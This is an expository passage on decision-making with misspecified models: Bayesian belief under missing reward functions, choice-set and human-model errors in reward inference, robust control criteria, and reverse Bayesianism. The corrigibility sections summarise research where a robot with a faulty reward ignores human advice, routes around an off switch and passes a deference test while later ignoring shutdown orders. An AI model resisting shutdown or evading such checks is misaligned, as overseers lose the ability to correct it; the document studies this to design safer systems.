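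The objection is strong when the sizes of the original numbers are meaningful. If a θ2 customer would pay only 0.08 for B and 0.06 for C, equalising variances would multiply his payments by about 121 and make him look nearly as important a source of income as the other customer. An owner who wants to make money should not rescale the payments. She would lose less by normalising satisfaction ratings from separate questionnaires.

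Variance also depends on which options the owner includes. Suppose she adds a product D, which θ1 rates at 0 and θ2 at 6. She would never make it, because C is at least as good for both customers, and starting with B teaches her just as much and pleases θ2 more. But with D included, the value of c that equalises the variances rises from 1.21 to 1.41, so she now starts with B instead of A. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) also reports a case in which an irrelevant option changes the choice under variance normalisation.

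That paper applies the method to sequential problems, which requires first deciding which variance to equalise. It uses Q(s, a), the expected total under one theory after taking action a in state s, and normalises it by its expected variance across time steps. These totals depend on what the agent will do later, so the scale and the policy depend on each other. The paper shows that its learning algorithm converges if the variances converge.

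*Statistical normalization methods* avoids the trouble with D by setting the scale once, over every decision the person might face. This also lets some decisions matter more than others according to a theory, and it prevents the cycles that can arise when each decision has its own scale, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. The paper concedes that hardly anyone could calculate such a scale, but says it is describing the right choice, not a procedure for finding it. The calculation requires a weight for every possible option, and the paper takes these weights from the person's most basic prior over the options she could face. An owner using this method would need that prior as well as her prior over θ.

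## Reward functions missing from the hypothesis set

A prior and a common scale cover only the reward functions that the decision maker has listed. Suppose the workshop's customer actually pays 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C, but the owner has listed only θ1 = (10, 0, 6) and θ2 = (0, 8, 6). As with the adversarial customer, she makes A and then B and earns nothing, although making C twice would have earned 12.

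Her arithmetic was correct. When A's failure rules out θ1, Bayes' rule moves all of θ1's probability to θ2, because θ2 is the only candidate left on her list.

The missing function is one of the 64 in the full construction. She dropped it when she assumed that the customer values exactly one of A and B. A small hypothesis set makes planning and learning much easier, but it carries this risk. Even the full set of 64 omits some possible reward functions. For example, a customer might send A back and claim 5 in damages. That payment of −5 is not among her four consequences, so none of the 64 functions includes it.

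Omitting the true reward function sometimes does no harm. If the true rewards are (10, 8, 6), she makes A, sees 10, becomes wrongly certain of θ1 and makes A again. She still earns 20, the most possible from this customer.

Giving the missing function even a small probability helps if there is time to act on what she learns. Suppose the contract lasts ten weeks and she gives (0, 0, 6) a probability of 0.01. She still makes A and then B, but after the second failure she knows that (0, 0, 6) is the true function, and she earns 48 from C in the remaining eight weeks. With only θ1 and θ2 on her list, the second failure has probability 0 under every candidate, so applying Bayes' rule would require dividing by 0 and her updated belief is undefined.

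### Where the belief settles

Noisy feedback can hide the problem for much longer, because every observation is then possible under every candidate. Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian belief in this situation. Under fairly general conditions, it concentrates on the candidate nearest to the truth. The distance is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

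where p(y) is the true probability of observation y and q(y) is its probability under the candidate. The distance is 0 only if the two distributions agree. With each independent observation, the logarithm of the odds between two candidates moves towards the nearer one by the difference between their distances, on average. The odds therefore grow exponentially, even if both candidates are wrong.

Suppose A now pays 10 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing, while C still pays 6. A's chance of success is 0.9 under the owner's first candidate and 0.4 under the second. The true chance is 0.65, halfway between them. But the relative entropy is 0.227 for the first candidate and 0.127 for the second, because the first implies that only 10% of sales fail, when 35% do.

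If she began with equal probabilities and has records of 100 sales with 65 successes, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of 0.4. She therefore makes C, which brings in 6 a week, although A would bring in 6.5 on average. Making C gives her no information about A, so her belief will not change. More records would only have made her more confident in 0.4.

If two candidates are equally near the truth, the belief need not settle on either. The decision maker's actions can also affect which candidate is nearest, since they determine what she observes. In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo built this dependence into an equilibrium concept, the Berk–Nash equilibrium. In it, people act optimally given their beliefs, and they assign probability only to candidates that best fit the data their actions produce.

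If the owner suspects that neither candidate is right, it is odd to say that she gives 0.4 a probability of more than 99.99%. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) suggest reading such a number as her probability that this candidate is the best fit on the list. The number then makes sense, but she can still choose the wrong product by relying on the best fit.

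### Mistakes about what a person could have chosen

The belief can go wrong even when Θ contains the true reward function, because the feedback rule may be wrong. Suppose a θ1 customer visits another shop where A has sold out, and chooses C over B. The owner hears about the purchase but thinks all three products were available. She uses the Boltzmann choice model with β = 0.5.

The purchase should raise her belief in θ1 from 0.5 to 0.78 if she uses the correct set of options. Her belief falls to 0.31 when she uses the wrong set, because she thinks the customer passed over A. In a two-week contract with visible payments, she therefore starts with B and earns 10 from this customer instead of 20.

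Freedman, Shah and Dragan simulated this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). A robot had to cross a 20 × 20 grid with lava in some squares. It was unsure how much the human valued avoiding lava and finishing quickly. The simulated human demonstrated the best path in her own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. For each type of mistake, the experiment used four grids and six random pairs of sets per grid.

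Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the human's real options:

| Robot's assumed set | Was the best path available to the human? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Some options missing, others added | No | 2.059 |

Regret can be negative because a mistake sometimes happens to push the belief towards the truth. The median regret was 0 for every type, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The mean of 2.059 comes largely from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

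In the disastrous cases, the human had only bad paths to choose from and picked the least bad. The robot did not know about the worse paths and thought she could have taken shorter ones with less lava. To the robot, she seemed to have chosen the worst path available, so it concluded that she liked lava and long journeys, when she disliked both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, since this makes the worst type of mistake less likely. That seems sensible, but it would not have helped the workshop owner, whose assumed set was already too large. Freedman and colleagues also point out that randomly chosen sets are unrealistic. In a separate test with a more natural bias, where the human considered only paths that ended at the goal, the robot's regret was 0.666.

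### Mistakes about how people choose

A robot may know a person's options and still have the wrong model of how she picks among them. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew a person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption did much more damage than the irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted human walks to a small nearby reward because she does not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much.

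No model of human choice will be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The paper considers a robot that picks the reward parameter under which the observed actions are most likely. For any problem with continuous actions, any data and any assumed model, it constructs a human who is arbitrarily close to that model in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data. The squared error in the inferred parameter is still more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameters in Θ.

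The construction changes the human's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, which real people are unlikely to match. Hong and colleagues therefore add the condition that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameter. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error is then at most

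(2/c) × D

where D is the average relative entropy between the real human's choices and the model's, and c measures how strong the concavity is. If a better model halves D, the bound halves too. In their experiments with grids and a lunar landing game, including one with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wide class of models, including the three standard ones, is not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. If either is wrong, the inferred reward function can have different optimal policies from the true one.

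The discount factor shows why. Suppose the observer assumes a factor of γ′, and add γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. If the factor really is γ′, these additions cancel along every path except for −Φ(s₀), so they do not affect which policy is best, and the observer cannot detect them from behaviour. If the factor is really γ, they leave an extra

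(γ′ − γ) Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

which can differ between policies. Since Φ can be as large as one likes, even a tiny error in the discount factor can change the best policy.

This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, which they also apply to wrong discount factors and transitions, because they assume that the data identify a single reward parameter and their concavity condition excludes changes in θ that leave behaviour the same. The bound is reassuring when Θ is restricted enough for behaviour to determine the reward. It limits only the error in the parameter, and Hong and colleagues note that a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in a new environment.

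### An assistant that has no reason to defer

In the off-switch game, a robot with a correct belief never loses by letting a rational human decide. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a faulty reward function removes this reason to defer. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

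The faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human advises. The fault and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected total is (0.5 × 2) + (0.45 × 1) − 2.5 = −1.05.

Giving the human an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Switching off is worth 0, and the faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of at least 2 under every θ. The human's order might change the robot's belief about θ, but under any belief the risky action still has a higher expected value than switching off. The inequality in favour of waiting still holds within the robot's model, but that model does not contain the true reward function.

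Carey then considers a robot that must shut down when ordered. The human can now earn 0.9 on average by recommending the safe action and switching off any robot that ignores her. But the faulty version of the robot takes a route on which the switch does not work, if one is available.

Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the game is worth 0. If the reward equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the switch works when the robot does slightly worse by avoiding it than by allowing it, but when the robot does slightly better by avoiding it, the expected total is negative again.

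Carey's examples show that the theorems give no guarantee when the assistant's prior or reward formula is wrong, which is when people most need the switch. He does not claim that every misspecified assistant resists shutdown. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The assistant must also have no incentive to remove the module, but he leaves open how to ensure this.

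*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the same problem for POMDPs in which an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. It proves that no single reward function meets all five of its criteria for accepting correction in every such POMDP. It instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. Designers then don't have to trade safety against task reward, but they still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

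### Planning as if every model were slightly wrong

A decision maker who distrusts all her models can allow for errors in them when she plans. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from a set Q of models that she takes seriously, and value an option f by

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

Here p ranges over all probability distributions, u is utility, and c(p, q) is a penalty that is 0 only if p = q. The decision maker looks for the distribution that is worst for her option, but distributions far from all her models count for less. Maxmin over a set of priors instead considers every distribution in the set equally and ignores all others.

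The most convenient penalty is λD(p ‖ q), where a smaller λ means more fear of misspecification. The value then has a closed form:

V(f) = min over q in Q of { −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(f) ÷ λ)] }

Suppose the owner has two models of A, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. A pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, C pays 6 for certain, and utility is money. The less favourable model determines the value of A:

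| λ | Value of A | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of misspecification (λ = ∞) | 7.00 | 6 | A |
| 20 | 6.44 | 6 | A |
| 10 | 5.84 | 6 | C |
| 5 | 4.65 | 6 | C |

At λ = 10, the worst distribution gives A a success probability of about 0.46. The expected payment is 4.62, and the penalty for moving away from 0.7 adds 1.22. She switches to C when λ falls below about 11.5.

The criterion follows from axioms about two rankings. In the first, one option ranks above another only if it does better under every model, after allowing for errors in that model. At λ = 10, A is worth 8.41 under the first model and 5.84 under the second, so this ranking does not determine whether A is better than C. The second ranking must compare every pair of options, and an axiom called caution makes it favour the certain payment.

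The owner still has to choose λ, which represents her attitude and cannot be estimated from the data. More seriously for her, the penalty is infinite if p gives positive probability to something that q rules out. Her original table has two models, each of which puts probability 1 on one row. Any distribution that gives (0, 0, 6) positive probability therefore gets an infinite penalty, so this customer has no effect on the criterion, however small λ is.

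She can still plan for the worst case over θ1 and θ2. If she does not randomise, that leads her to make C twice, which happens to suit the missing customer. But if C paid only 4, she would start with B, because that plan guarantees her 10 if the customer is on her list. A customer who values only C would then pay her nothing, when she could have earned 8 by making C twice.

### Doubts about the prior and doubts about the models

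An owner might trust her two models of A but not the probabilities she has given them, or she might distrust the models themselves. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, give each doubt its own penalty parameter, with smaller values representing more doubt. The parameter ξ₁ limits how far she changes the prior, and ξ₂ limits how far she changes the likelihood, which is the distribution of outcomes under each θ.

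With relative entropy for both penalties, she first works out a cautious value for each model,

W(θ) = −ξ₂ ln E[exp(−u ÷ ξ₂) | θ]

and then combines these values cautiously:

V = −ξ₁ ln Σ π(θ) exp(−W(θ) ÷ ξ₁)

where π is her prior. For A, with a prior of 1/2 on each of the two models, this gives:

| Doubt about the prior | Doubt about the models | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.00 |
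| ξ₁ = 10 | None | 7.95 |
| Extreme (ξ₁ near 0) | None | 7.00 |
| None | ξ₂ = 10 | 7.13 |
| ξ₁ = 10 | ξ₂ = 10 | 7.05 |
| Extreme (ξ₁ near 0) | ξ₂ = 10 | 5.84 |

Doubts about the prior alone cannot make her prefer C, because A is worth at least 7 under any weighting of the two models. She could prefer C only if she also doubted the models themselves. The last row is the same as the 2025 criterion with λ = 10.

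If ξ₁ = ξ₂, the owner can average her models into one predictive probability, here 0.8, and apply a single penalty to it. Hansen and Sargent consider setting the two equal too restrictive for many problems. Keeping the doubts separate lets her see which one affects her decision more, and so whether to look for better evidence about how common each kind of customer is or about how well the models describe them. But their method cannot add a kind of customer missing from her list, because any θ with probability 0 under the original prior still has probability 0 under a changed one.

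### Adding what was missing

When someone discovers a possibility she had left out, she can enlarge the state space. Karni distinguishes two ways in which Cᴬ grows. If the owner discovers that a customer may claim damages, so that a payment can be −5, there are five consequences instead of four and 5³ = 125 functions, 61 of them new. If she instead invents a product D, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions, but each one adds a payment for D to one of the original 64. Karni calls the first change a genuine expansion and the second, which only splits the old states more finely, a refinement.

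She may also find that an action can have a consequence she knew about but had thought impossible for that action. For example, the function (0, 0, 6) was always among the 64, but she had given it probability 0.

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from 0, so she needs another rule for assigning probabilities after the discovery. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in 2013, called "reverse Bayesianism". Each old possibility loses the same fraction of its probability to the new ones, so the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian learning also preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities that remain, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them.

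If the owner gives (0, 0, 6) a probability of x, the rule leaves (1 − x)/2 for each of θ1 and θ2. Starting with A and switching to B if A fails is then worth 14(1 − x), while making C twice is still worth 12. She should start with A if x is below 1/7 and make C twice if x is above 1/7. At x = 0.2, for example, the discovery changes her plan even though she still thinks θ1 and θ2 are equally likely.

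The rule doesn't determine x, and her decision depends on x. Keeping the old ratio can also be unreasonable if the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. For example, if she learns about damages from a rival, and all the rival's complaints came from customers who otherwise like A, she may have reason to change her estimate of how common such customers are.

The rule also applies only after the discovery. Karni and Vierø's later work models people who expect to discover consequences that they cannot yet describe. The owner could likewise reserve some probability for "something else". But to compare A with C, she needs to know what each would earn in that case. Once she fills in those numbers, she has added one more reward function to her list, and the true one may still be missing.

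### Testing the fit

Bayes' rule compares candidates only with one another, so the owner needs a separate test of whether any of them fits. In the example with 65 successes in 100 sales, a success probability of 0.4 would produce at least 65 successes less than once in a million times. A probability of 0.9 would produce 65 or fewer even more rarely. Testing each candidate this way would have given her reason to doubt both, even though her belief put nearly all its probability on one.

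However, a test can fail to give a warning in time. In the original workshop, the first payment of 0 is no surprise, because she gave it a probability of 1/2. The second is impossible under θ2, but by then the two-week contract is over. A robot can tell at once that it has misjudged a person's options if she chooses something it thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues say it should then revert to a safe baseline policy. But in the disasters they describe, the person always chose an option the robot thought possible, so the robot got no such warning.

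A failed test doesn't reveal the right answer either. The owner could fall back on C, which pays 6 in both rows, but this assumes that the customer missing from her list also pays 6 for it.

Some errors never show up in the data. In a test that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, the robot first does whatever the human recommends, then defers to her permanently if its model predicted her recommendations poorly. Carey imagines a robot whose program confuses a good action with a bad one and records both as the same action. The human recommends the good action every time, and the robot predicts this perfectly, so it passes the test. Once it acts on its own, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.
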